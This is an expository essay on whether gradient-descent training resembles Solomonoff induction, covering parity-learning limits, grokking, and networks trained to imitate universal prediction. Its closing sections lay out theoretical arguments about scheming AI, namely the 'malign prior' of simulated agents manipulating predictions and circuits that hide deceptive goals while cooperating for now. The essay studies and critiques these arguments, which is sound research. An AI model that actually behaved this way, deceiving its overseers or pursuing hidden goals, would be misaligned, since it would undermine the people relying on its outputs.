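A learner has to identify a secret subset of n input bits from random examples, each labeled with the parity of the bits in that subset. With n = 50, there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵.

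Linear algebra solves this problem quickly. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives one equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For three bits, suppose the input 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the top equation to the bottom one gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the subset contains bits 1 and 3.

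For 50 bits, slightly more than 50 examples are enough to identify the right subset. A wrong subset labels half of all inputs correctly, so it fits 60 random examples with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. The chance that any of the 10¹⁵ wrong subsets fits all 60 is less than one in 1,000. Solving the equations takes roughly 150,000 operations on single bits.

The answer is simple by the standards of both ideal learners. A program needs 50 bits to name the subset, plus a fixed routine to apply it, and a circuit needs at most 49 XOR gates.

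Standard training nevertheless fails. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked subsets at random and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, enough to compute the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training. At that size there are only about a billion subsets, few enough for a computer to test one by one.

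### Why gradients contain so little information

Write the labels as +1 for even and −1 for odd. Let h(x) be the correct label of input x and p(x) the network's output, and let the loss be ½(p(x) − h(x))². For one particular weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight changes. The gradient for this weight, averaged over all inputs, is

average of p(x) × g(x) − average of h(x) × g(x)

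Only the part after the minus sign depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly the labels correlate with g.

The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages 0. Functions with this property behave like perpendicular directions in space. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of g with all of them add up to at most the average of g(x)². If there are N possible subsets, the average squared correlation is therefore at most that amount divided by N. Adding this up over all the weights gives the theorem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove:

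variance of the gradient across possible targets ≤ G² ÷ N

where G² is the sum, over all the weights, of the average of g(x)².

If g(x)² averages 1 for each weight, the part of a weight's gradient that depends on the subset has a typical size of at most 1/√N. The table shows this limit for 50 input bits.

| Size of the hidden subset | Possible subsets, N | Bits needed to name one | Limit on the signal per weight |
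|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 14 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 21 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 33 | 0.00001 |
| Any | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 0.00000003 |

A gradient estimated from b random examples has a random error of about 1/√b per weight. If the subset can have any size, the signal in a weight's gradient stands out from this error only when b approaches 10¹⁵, the number of possible subsets. With smaller batches, the weights follow almost the same path whichever subset is correct.

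The theorem holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't solve the problem. But the theorem concerns the average over possible targets, and someone who knows the subset can choose a network that suits it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, for example, that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

### The statistical-query limit

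Michael Kearns studied a broader class of learners with the same weakness. A statistical-query learner receives averages over the data instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within some tolerance τ. It uses the answer to choose its next query. A gradient is also an average over the data, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients belongs to this class.

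The Pythagorean argument applies to these learners too. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with the part of a query that depends on the label. The same answer is within the tolerance for every other subset, so if the errors are as unhelpful as the tolerance allows, each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. When τ = 0.001, that is at most a million subsets per query, so finding the right one takes about a billion queries for n = 50 and about 10²⁴ for n = 100. Linear algebra avoids this limit because it combines individual examples instead of averaging them.

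*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a similar limit for gradient descent with random errors instead of the worst possible ones. The result covers any network of polynomial size, with any starting weights, that uses the full gradient at every step. Each update contains random noise with a variance of at least 2^(−n/10), and the learning rate and the size of the gradients are limited. For large enough n, the network can't beat guessing by even 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, which is about 10³⁰ steps when n is 1,000. Linear algebra would still work with noise this small in the labels, because rounding would remove it.

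Bayesian networks don't face this limit. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem, described earlier, shows that a suitably scaled Bayesian network can learn hidden parities from a polynomial amount of data. Step 3 therefore fails on this task when gradient descent uses the full gradient with a little noise.

The theory is more complicated for the small batches used in ordinary training. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) assumes that gradients are rounded to roughly the nearest multiple of ρ. If the batch size is much larger than log n ÷ ρ², SGD can learn only what statistical queries can. If it is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on some networks can imitate any learner that works from examples. With ρ = 0.001 and n = 50, the first result applies somewhere above four million examples per batch, and the second applies to batches of up to 124.

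Statistical queries therefore don't fully explain why the networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues failed. A conjecture by Abbe and Sandon would cover ordinary networks with random starting weights. It is based on the squared correlation between the target and a random network's output, averaged over many random networks. If this average shrinks faster than any power of n, they expect both full gradient descent and SGD to fail to learn the target in a polynomial number of steps, even without noise. If they are right, program length alone can't determine what a network can learn, because a hidden parity has a short program but very little correlation with random networks.

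### Small subsets and intermediate labels

Gradient descent can learn the parity of a few bits. Abbe and Sandon show that, with polynomial resources and at least a little noise, full gradient descent can learn the parity of a random subset of k bits only if k stays fixed as the number of input bits, n, grows. The table above suggests a reason. Allowing subsets of any size, rather than only three bits, raises the number of bits needed to name the subset from 14 to 50, but it lowers the limit on the signal by a factor of about 240,000.

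The Solomonoff prior also halves with each extra bit, but a Bayesian learner can make up for that with about one more example, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. For a learner that relies on averages, an extra bit doubles the number of candidates and roughly doubles the number of queries it needs at a given tolerance. In this respect, gradient descent is more like a search through the subsets one at a time than like Solomonoff induction.

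Extra labels can remove the difficulty. Suppose the training data include the running parity after each of the 50 bits, counting only the bits in the hidden subset. The running parity changes at a bit only if that bit is 1 and belongs to the subset, so the learner has to decide separately whether each bit belongs, instead of choosing among 10¹⁵ subsets at once. But only someone who already knows the subset can supply these labels.

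Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a related idea with pictures. Each input was a set of k small images of lines that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the k slopes. One part of the network scored each image, and another part combined the scores. The network learned much more slowly when the researchers trained it only on the final label than when they also supplied the slope of each line. The gap widened rapidly with k, until the network without the slope labels made no progress in 20,000 steps, though the other was trained for only 2,500. Both versions could represent the same solution, so the difference came from how much useful information the gradients contained.

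### A network built to run any learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon also prove that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD can learn it too, with almost the same accuracy, on a suitable network of polynomial size. This seems to contradict the failure on parity. The network's starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target. SGD must use one example at a time, but it can tolerate a little noise.

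The proof turns the network into a computer. Some parts carry out the steps of the chosen learning algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon design them so that SGD does not change their weights. Other weights serve as memory. To write to a particular memory weight, the network computes an output that makes the next SGD step change that weight in the intended way. SGD makes no change when the network's prediction is already correct, so the construction uses random bits to ensure that the network can still store such examples. To learn a hidden subset, the network could store the examples and solve the equations.

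In this construction, SGD does little more than write to memory. The preference for some functions over others comes from the algorithm that the designers built into the starting weights. If they had built in an algorithm that generalises badly, SGD would have run that instead. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which functions a network with random starting weights will learn. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with SGD in this way. They take the result to mean that any proof of a limit on deep learning must restrict the network, the starting weights or the training method.

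### The case that training finds programs

Although ordinary training fails on hidden subsets, researchers have found recognisable algorithms inside trained networks. In January 2026 Zach Furman used these findings to argue that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a computation composed of simple pieces, each of which uses only a few inputs. He hypothesises that gradient descent finds the kind of solution Solomonoff induction would favour, but much faster and without going through programs one by one.

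One of his main examples is addition modulo 113, in which a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A small transformer trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs soon gets all the training pairs right, but does no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues reported this kind of delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm such a network had learned.

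The network places each number on a circle. For a handful of whole numbers k, it represents the input a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka ÷ 113, and does the same for b. Later layers add the angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The network then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

the sum, over the chosen values of k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

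For example, if a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer is 37. For c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so every cosine equals 1. If the network uses k = 1, 20 and 40, the answer 37 gets a total of 3, while 38 gets 1.00 + 0.44 − 0.61 = 0.83. Researchers can confirm what each part does by removing it and seeing how the network's answers change.

The training loss was already close to its minimum before the network generalised, so a better fit to the training data doesn't explain the change. Furman attributes it to weight decay, at least in this example. The new algorithm, which uses cosines, is much simpler than a table of thousands of answers. But most programming languages can add two numbers and take the remainder in a few characters, so it isn't the shortest program for the task, and program length alone would not have led anyone to expect it.

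Furman also draws on research into image classifiers. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to dogs' heads and receives strong input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Furman accepts that researchers have rarely explained a network this clearly, and that such cases don't prove that training always finds programs. He suggests that networks that are harder to interpret may also contain programs, in a form that current tools can't read. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since a network that nobody can interpret doesn't count against it.

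A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected that the idea was trivial, because programs are just elaborate curves that one can fit to data. Furman replied that he was claiming neural networks search for programs when they fit curves. He finds this surprising, since polynomial regression also fits curves but doesn't search for programs in any interesting sense. After rereading the argument, the commenter wondered who would deny that networks build solutions from reusable parts. They expected networks to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest, with some of the tangled connections common in living things.

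The two largely agree that networks reuse parts. But this reuse is only weak evidence for Furman's bolder claim that training approximates Solomonoff induction, and the hidden subset problem is evidence against it. The labels in that problem follow an exact, simple rule that ordinary training misses, although Furman writes that networks can learn whatever structure is present. Linear algebra finds the rule almost immediately, so the general difficulty of searching through programs doesn't explain the failure.

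Furman regards the search as an unsolved problem. He suggests that programs that share parts may lie close together in the space of weights, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program piece by piece, though he calls this idea speculative.

### Simple and reachable

Bushnaq, Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob had discussed the same problem in December 2024. Their discussion began with slides in which Bushnaq used the argument from unread bits to present deep learning as a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction. He stressed that the slides were an oversimplified sketch.

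Hänni objected that local search misses many simple ideas, such as the wheel, which evolution has struggled to invent. He thought SGD could not invent most mathematical concepts at any feasible scale, and recommended the hidden-subset problem as an example to keep in mind. In his view, people find new concepts mainly by thinking about what kind of concept they need, not by making small improvements to old ones.

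Bushnaq answered that a learner can get far in small steps if each step changes what it tries next. Someone designing a car might first find a design that works in an imagined world where wheels turn without an engine, then use it as a starting point for a real car. Useful rules for choosing the next problem could also come from earlier learning. This is a reasonable account of how a learner might get past some obstacles, but each step must still bring some benefit.

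Vaintrob made that requirement explicit. He argued that at each point training favours the most efficient solution among small changes to the current one, so a "learning story" must connect a typical starting point to the final algorithm. Bushnaq agreed that what SGD can find matters a great deal and that his slides had left this out.

Parity and modular addition show the difference such a path can make. Suppose a network has found 49 of the 50 bits in a hidden subset. The parity of those 49 bits agrees with the correct label on exactly half of all inputs, so outputting it is no better than guessing. Accuracy improves only when the network finds the last bit. In modular addition, a single value of k already helps. With k = 1 alone, the right answer has the highest score and 56 of the 112 wrong answers have negative scores. Each further value of k can widen the gap between the right answer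 and the wrong ones.

Hänni described something similar from Vaintrob's research on networks that learn other group operations, which generalise addition. The trained network seems to add up the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. Vaintrob expects solutions found this way to be more modular than the most efficient ones, because training can improve the modules separately. This would also explain why a network might learn the method with cosines instead of the shortest program. It doesn't fully explain why the network memorised the training pairs first and generalised only much later.

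If Vaintrob is right, knowing that a solution has a large share of the prior isn't enough to predict that training will find it. One also has to identify intermediate solutions that lower the loss or the penalty on large weights. These depend on what the network has already learned. Vaintrob points out that a network with some grasp of language and logic could solve parity by a more roundabout route. Unlike a network with random weights, for example, a language model that can already write a program to solve linear equations has a way to find the hidden subset.

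## Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

A language model that works out a hidden subset from the examples in its prompt learns without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The trained network uses the earlier symbols in a sequence to predict the next one. Gradient descent is a separate learner, which learns the weights from the training data. Either learner could resemble Solomonoff induction without the other doing so.

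Suppose gradient descent produces a network that imitates context-tree weighting perfectly. In context, this network is a Bayesian learner with a known prior, but the prior came from the training sequences. If those sequences had followed another rule, the same training method would have produced a network with a different prior. Conversely, even if gradient descent strongly favours short programs, training only on the sequence 010101… could produce a network that alternates forever and learns nothing from its context. So evidence that a trained network predicts like Solomonoff induction isn't evidence that gradient descent selects functions that way, and steps 2 and 3 are about gradient descent.

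### Why training on many sources produces a mixture

Suppose half of all training sequences come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin. Nobody tells the network which coin produced which sequence. Out of 1,600 sequences, about 900 start with three heads: all 800 from the first coin and about 100 from the fair one. About 850 of these continue with a fourth head. The network therefore minimizes its log loss by giving heads a probability of 850/900, or about 94%, after three heads.

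A Bayesian learner gives the same answer. After three heads, it assigns a weight of 8/9 to the always-heads coin and 1/9 to the fair coin, so the probability of another head is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. Nobody programmed this calculation into the network, but it is the best way to predict such data.

In general, let each training sequence come from a source ν with probability w(ν). The probability that a training sequence is x is then

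ξ(x) = the sum over all sources of w(ν) × ν(x)

which is a Bayesian mixture with the frequencies of the sources as its prior. If a network gives x the probability ρ(x), its average log loss is

H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

The entropy H(ξ) depends only on the data. The divergence D(ξ‖ρ) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the mixture's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the mixture has the lowest possible loss. If the sources are the programs of a universal machine, and a program of length ℓ appears with frequency proportional to 2^(−ℓ), this mixture is the Solomonoff prior.

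The argument requires unlimited data, a network that can represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the minimum loss. The method's inductive bias doesn't matter, because with unlimited data only one set of predictions minimizes the loss. The argument therefore can't provide evidence about the inductive bias of gradient descent.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction using the outputs of randomly generated programs. Each program had 200 memory cells and, because a random program may run forever, was stopped after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. As these limits and the number of samples grow, the distribution of outputs approaches the Solomonoff prior.

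Their programming language has seven instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, form loops, and print. The sampler chooses an instruction only when the running program first reaches it, and every combination of instructions is valid. If all instructions are equally likely, a particular ten-instruction program has probability 7⁻¹⁰, about one in 280 million.

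Only about 0.02% of the random programs printed anything without an obvious regularity. Grau-Moya and colleagues later built a sampler that raised this share to 2.5%, but they had not yet retrained their networks with it when they reported their results. They also proved that, under mild conditions, any computable sampler that gives every program a positive probability still produces a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine. So the sampler, like the machine, affects which patterns the network learns quickly.

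They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, which have a built-in memory. Each kind came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

The clearest result came from separate networks trained on sequences from random context trees instead of random programs. For these data, context-tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over trees, so the best possible predictions are known. The largest transformer matched them on sequences of 256 bits, and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a network that predicts as an exact Bayesian mixture would, although this mixture does not include all programs.

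Nobody can compute the best predictions for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction on this machine. They removed redundant instructions from the program behind each test sequence and counted log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.8, for each remaining instruction. A program with 20 remaining instructions, for example, gives a limit of about 56 bits. Larger networks generally predicted better, and every network had an average loss below the average limit. Even a recurrent network with a single layer of 16 units was below it, which suggests that the limit is too loose to show how close any network came to Solomonoff induction. Many other programs print the same output, so Solomonoff induction may lose far fewer bits than the limit.

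The networks also performed worse on longer sequences. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, the length of their training sequences, and their errors were often about ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction holds at every length, so the transformers had learned at most an approximation that works for the lengths they were trained on.

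A transformer's depth may be another limit, since simulating 1,000 steps one by one would take about 1,000 layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can sometimes use fewer layers. To simulate a simple machine with a fixed number of states, a transformer needs a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks trained on random programs on 15 other tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The transformers did better than a predictor that guesses uniformly, but the gain in accuracy was small. On sequences from context trees, LSTMs gained the most. The networks therefore learned some patterns from random programs that are useful on other tasks, but this is weak evidence of universality, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share this property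 with Solomonoff induction.

In these experiments, gradient descent had its own learning problem, inferring the distribution of program outputs from samples. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes the ideal learner for that problem, which would keep a weighted list of possible universal priors and update the weights as samples arrive. This learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction, and the trained networks' success doesn't show that gradient descent resembles it.

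### When the network is only nearly right

Real networks don't reach the minimum loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask whether the mixture's guarantees still hold for a network whose average log loss on a whole sequence is at most η bits above the minimum. They call a guarantee robust if it holds, perhaps in a weaker form, for every such network. They measure error by the total squared error used in the bound described earlier.

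For a source that makes up a share w of the training sequences, the exact mixture has an expected total error of at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence gets. For the approximate network, Li and Teng prove that

total error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η ÷ w)

with the constant rounded. The table shows both limits for a network that is within 0.01 bits of the minimum.

| Share of training sequences | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the network |
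|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | 22 |
| About 1 in a million | 14 | 11,500 |
| About 1 in a billion | 21 | 11.8 million |

The total error is still finite for every source, but for rare sources the bound on it is too large to be useful. Under the Solomonoff prior, w is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the term η ÷ w.

Li and Teng also prove that this term is unavoidable in the worst case. For example, a source might always print the same sequence, whose opening symbols occur in one training sequence in a million. A network could predict perfectly except that, after this opening, it gives 50% to each symbol for the next 10,000 predictions. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but only on one sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On the rare source itself, each of the 10,000 predictions adds 1/2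 to the squared error, for a total of 5,000. Under the Solomonoff prior, a construction like this works for infinitely many sources.

On average, the network predicts almost as well as the mixture. Li and Teng prove that when sources are drawn as often as they occur in training, the network's expected error exceeds the mixture's by at most ln 2 × η, or about 0.007 in this example. The two results are compatible because an extra error of 5,000 on one sequence in a million adds only 0.005 to the average. A network can therefore do almost perfectly on a benchmark that averages over many common tasks and still fail on a rare task. Li and Teng offer this as a partial explanation of why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly in unusual cases.

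Such failures are consistent with the theorem but don't follow from it. Some networks within 0.01 bits of the minimum also handle the rare source well. Whether training produces one of these networks depends on the inductive bias of gradient descent, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A third theorem covers tests that use a different mix of sources from training. If no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the average error exceeds that of the best predictor for the test mix by at most

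ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(C × η))²

If a family of tasks makes up a millionth of the training data, C is a million, and with η = 0.01 this limit is about 7,600. If the developers raise the family's share to a tenth and train the network to within 0.01 bits of the new minimum, the limit falls to about 3. Li and Teng see this as a reason to collect or generate extra data for important but rare tasks.

The same theorem shows that changing the universal machine can matter much more for an approximation. Suppose two machines can imitate each other with programs of 20 bits. Exact Solomonoff induction then loses at most 20 extra bits by using the wrong one. For an approximate network, C can be as large as 4²⁰, about a trillion, so even with η = 0.01 the limit on the average error is in the billions. This is only an upper limit, but it makes the invariance theorem far less reassuring for networks than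 for the ideal learner.

Li and Teng also consider training on a limited number of sequences. A network may then give zero probability to something it has never seen, which makes its expected log loss infinite. Squared error avoids this problem, and they show that the part of the squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The rate depends on the sources and the length of the sequences, so the result doesn't determine how many sequences are enough. They report that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

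### Do language models already approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models minimise the same log loss on text. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from context may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. In 2024, Young and Witbrock proposed modelling transformers as resource-limited approximations of it, but their proposal does not prove that training produces such approximations. Wan and Mei made the stronger claim in 2025 that lowering a language model's loss amounts to approximating the Solomonoff prior. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject that claim as a statement about the loss alone.

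Wan and Mei's argument starts from arithmetic coding, a method that turns any predictor into a compressor. A text to which the model gives probability P gets a code of about −log₂ P bits. This code, together with the model and a decoder, forms a program that prints the text. A lower loss makes the program shorter and so increases its weight. Let M̄(x) be the total weight of all the programs of this kind that print x. Then

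M̄(x) ≤ M(x)

because the Solomonoff prior M(x) also includes every other program that prints x.

The inequality is correct, but a similar one holds for any computable predictor, including Laplace's rule. It is a form of dominance, and it shows that Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as the language model, not the reverse. Suppose a model's loss is 1,000 bits on a text that a 100-bit program can print. M(x) is then at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while M̄(x) may be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Reducing the model's loss to 900 bits would raise M̄(x) but leave it far below M(x).

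According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M for the text so far. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which can't hold for every text. For any computable model such as M̄, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the model falls further and further behind M. Even where the assumption holds, M̄ has to be very close to M for the two to make similar predictions. If M̄ can be anywhere between half of M and all of it, a next symbol with a probability of 0.4 under M could have any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 under M̄.

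The training data are also a problem. At the minimum loss, a language model reproduces the mixture of sources in its training text, weighted by how often they occur. That mixture would match the Solomonoff prior only if simpler sources were more common, in the right proportions. But people publish far more English contracts than lists of the powers of 7 in base 5, even though a few lines of code can print the powers and nobody knows a comparably short program that writes contracts.

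### The objection that the data do the work

Zenil and colleagues argue more generally that the log loss contains no list of programs and no weights that depend on their length. Filtering the training data or repeating parts of it moves the minimum of the loss to the new distribution, and more computing power only brings the network closer to that distribution. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, the preference for short programs therefore came from the program that generated the data, not from the optimiser. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn to weigh programs by length, but deny that the loss function is enough to make it do so.

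The formula H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ) supports them, and nothing in Grau-Moya and colleagues' theory contradicts it. But how well the trained network approximates Solomonoff induction depends on its predictions, wherever the preference came from. Zenil and colleagues also tested those predictions.

One experiment tested 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. It compared each model's loss with that of the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts from how often each digit has appeared so far. By dominance, a mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A deficit of 128 bits averages more than five bits per digit, so that model must have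 repeatedly given very low probabilities to the digits that came next.

The limit of 3.32 bits assumes that the mixture gives the code a tenth of its weight, though. A mixture that gives it a thousandth can fall 10 bits behind. When Zenil and colleagues continued to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled between about 7 and 13 bits behind, as such a mixture might. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against them. The models had to continue bare strings of digits, an unusual task for a language model, and the researchers discarded any probability that a model gave to other symbols, in one case up to 83%. They also measured how a model's loss depends on program length. An apparent trend with model size on this measure largely disappeared when they put a space after each digit. Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusions to this class of sequences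 and this format.

Another of their tests is less informative, because the Solomonoff prior itself would fail it. They asked whether each model's predictions could come from any mixture of 177,591 simple programs, and rejected this in 80 of 91 comparisons. Every program in the set is deterministic, so a mixture of them gives zero probability to any continuation that none of them prints. But the Solomonoff prior gives every finite string a positive probability.

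Zenil and colleagues tested gradient descent as the learner by training a small transformer from scratch on the first 16 bits of a single sequence and having it predict the next 64. Over 48 sequences, it got 54% of the bits right. A method that searched a list of 11,250 rules for those that fit, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, got 65%. The comparison favours the search, because its list always contained the right rule. Giving equal weight to all the rules that fit did even better, at 75%, so the preference for short programs doesn't explain the advantage. The experiment shows that a transformer trained on 16 bits is a poor learner, but it provides little evidence about one trained on a large part of the internet.

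### How far the training text can replace program length

The information vantage point of Ebtekar and colleagues suggests the best reply to the objection about data. If the tape contains the model's training text, a program can specify a source that produced one document in 1,000 with about 10 bits, plus a routine for learning a source from its documents. Solomonoff induction with this tape therefore gives the source a weight of at least a constant fraction of its frequency, even if the source's program would be enormous without the tape. English contracts, for example, are simple relative to this tape. A source's frequency in the training text sets an upper limit on its program length given the tape, so frequency is not an arbitrary substitute for program length.

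This reply works in only one direction, because whatever is common in the text has a short description given the text, but many things with short descriptions are rare or absent from it. "Write the alphabet backwards and double every third letter" takes one line to state, and perhaps no training document follows this rule. Solomonoff induction would give the rule a useful weight, but the mixture that minimises the training loss might give it almost none. Li and Teng's worst case shows that a network can come very close to the minimum loss and still predict such a sequence badly.

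Language models follow many instructions of this kind, including ones they have probably never seen. Frequency alone can't explain this. The models may have learned to combine familiar operations, which would bring them closer to weighing programs by length than the training data require. If so, the architecture and gradient descent are partly responsible, and finding out how much they contribute requires evidence about how training generalises from limited data.

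Zenil and colleagues are therefore right that minimising log loss doesn't by itself produce a preference for short programs, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks don't show that gradient descent has one. The networks are still good evidence that a network can learn to predict as a Bayesian mixture would, at least for context trees and for sequences no longer than those in training. For language models, the mixture argument supports at most the claim that they make approximately Bayesian predictions on the kinds of text that were common in training.

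## What the ideal learners have been used to argue about scheming AI

A learner that prefers simple hypotheses can be dangerous if some of the simple hypotheses that fit its data contain agents with their own goals. AI safety researchers have based arguments on this possibility since 2016, first about Solomonoff induction, then about circuits, and later about networks trained by gradient descent.

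### The malign prior

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano claimed that the Solomonoff prior is malign. He meant that some of its short programs contain reasoning agents, who would shape its predictions for their own ends.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, since the prior doesn't charge for running time.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and gain control of large resources.
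3. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They make some easily located part of their universe match the data those people have seen so far, and then continue it in whatever way serves their goals.
5. The programs that simulate such a universe and print that part of it have at least as much total weight as the programs that honestly describe the source of the data.

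It follows that these beings control a large share of the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives one reason to take premise 5 seriously. If another universe has simpler laws than ours, the shortest way to predict a person in our universe might be to simulate that universe and find the person in a simulation its inhabitants are running. The inhabitants could then alter their simulation to change the prediction.

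Premise 5 depends on how many bits each program needs, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an honest program needs 300 bits for the laws of our universe and 200 bits to pick out the camera that recorded the data from everything else in it. The beings' universe needs 250 bits, and finding the region they write to takes another 50. They also have to divide that region among the data streams they want to imitate. If they imitate 2¹⁵⁰ streams, finding the right one takes 150 bits, for a total of 450. Their program then has 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the honest one, because they imitate only streams that affect important decisions, while the honest program has to distinguish the camera from every other place. If their universe needed 60 more bits, the honest program would have 2¹⁰ times the weight of theirs. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they depend on the universal machine.

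The error bound for Solomonoff induction limits the damage the beings can do but doesn't prevent it. A program that prints one wrong bit loses all its weight, so the beings can't keep misleading the learner. But one false prediction may be enough if they pick the right moment, and the bound doesn't rule that out. In the example, the learner would lose only about 50 bits on that prediction, and the bound allows 500.

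Belrose has said she may well agree that the Solomonoff prior is malign in Christiano's sense, and she takes this as a reason not to use it as a model of real machine learning. So the two sides disagree less about the ideal learner than about whether conclusions about it apply to trained networks.

### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A small circuit can't simulate a whole universe. In 2018 Christiano asked whether the danger disappears if we choose the smallest circuit that does a task well enough, instead of the shortest program. The danger here is that the circuit contains an unintended agent, which does the task only because it has worked out that this serves its own goals. There is an informal argument that the smallest circuit can't contain such an agent.

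1. Suppose the smallest circuit for a task does contain such an agent.
2. Some of its gates work out that doing the task serves the agent's goals.
3. If we remove those gates and make the rest of the circuit do the task unconditionally, we get a smaller circuit that performs just as well.
4. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest.

Premise 3 is doubtful, because the agent's goal may be part of how the circuit does the task. Suppose a planner takes 10,000 gates, and recognising the outcome that the designers want takes another 500. An agent with a cruder goal might recognise its preferred outcome with 50 gates and use 300 more to work out that it should cooperate for now. Its circuit would have 10,350 gates, fewer than the honest agent's 10,500. Removing the 300 gates would leave a planner with the wrong goal, which might not do the task.

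The smallest circuit can do harm only on inputs for which the task doesn't specify the right output, for example because the test covers only some of the inputs. If the task specifies the right output for every possible input, any circuit that does it perfectly is harmless, whatever goes on inside it.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit would be deceptive for at least some tasks. In outline:

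1. Some tasks present so many different environments that a circuit can't store a good policy for each one.
2. The smallest circuit for such a task therefore has to learn a policy when it meets an environment, much as AI developers train networks today.
3. With few gates to spare, it accepts a policy because the policy performs well, without checking why.
4. Some deceptive policies perform well, and they can be easier to find than honest ones.

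For those tasks, the smallest circuit can run a deceptive policy. The construction makes it plausible that limiting the number of gates doesn't by itself rule out deception. But premise 4 is very close to what people dispute about ordinary training, so the argument gives little independent reason to expect deception. It also shows at most that such tasks exist, not that they are common.

Hubinger wrote in 2024 that he no longer thinks a circuit prior might rule out deceptive models. Belrose thinks Hubinger is very likely wrong that minimal circuits can be deceptive. Most of Hubinger's published formal work on such priors deals with the easier problem of whether a model answers questions truthfully or gives the answers a human would give.

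Even a proof that the smallest circuit is always honest wouldn't rule out deception under the circuit prior. The prior adds up the weight of all the circuits that fit the data, and slightly larger deceptive circuits could still have a considerable share of that weight.

### Counting schemers

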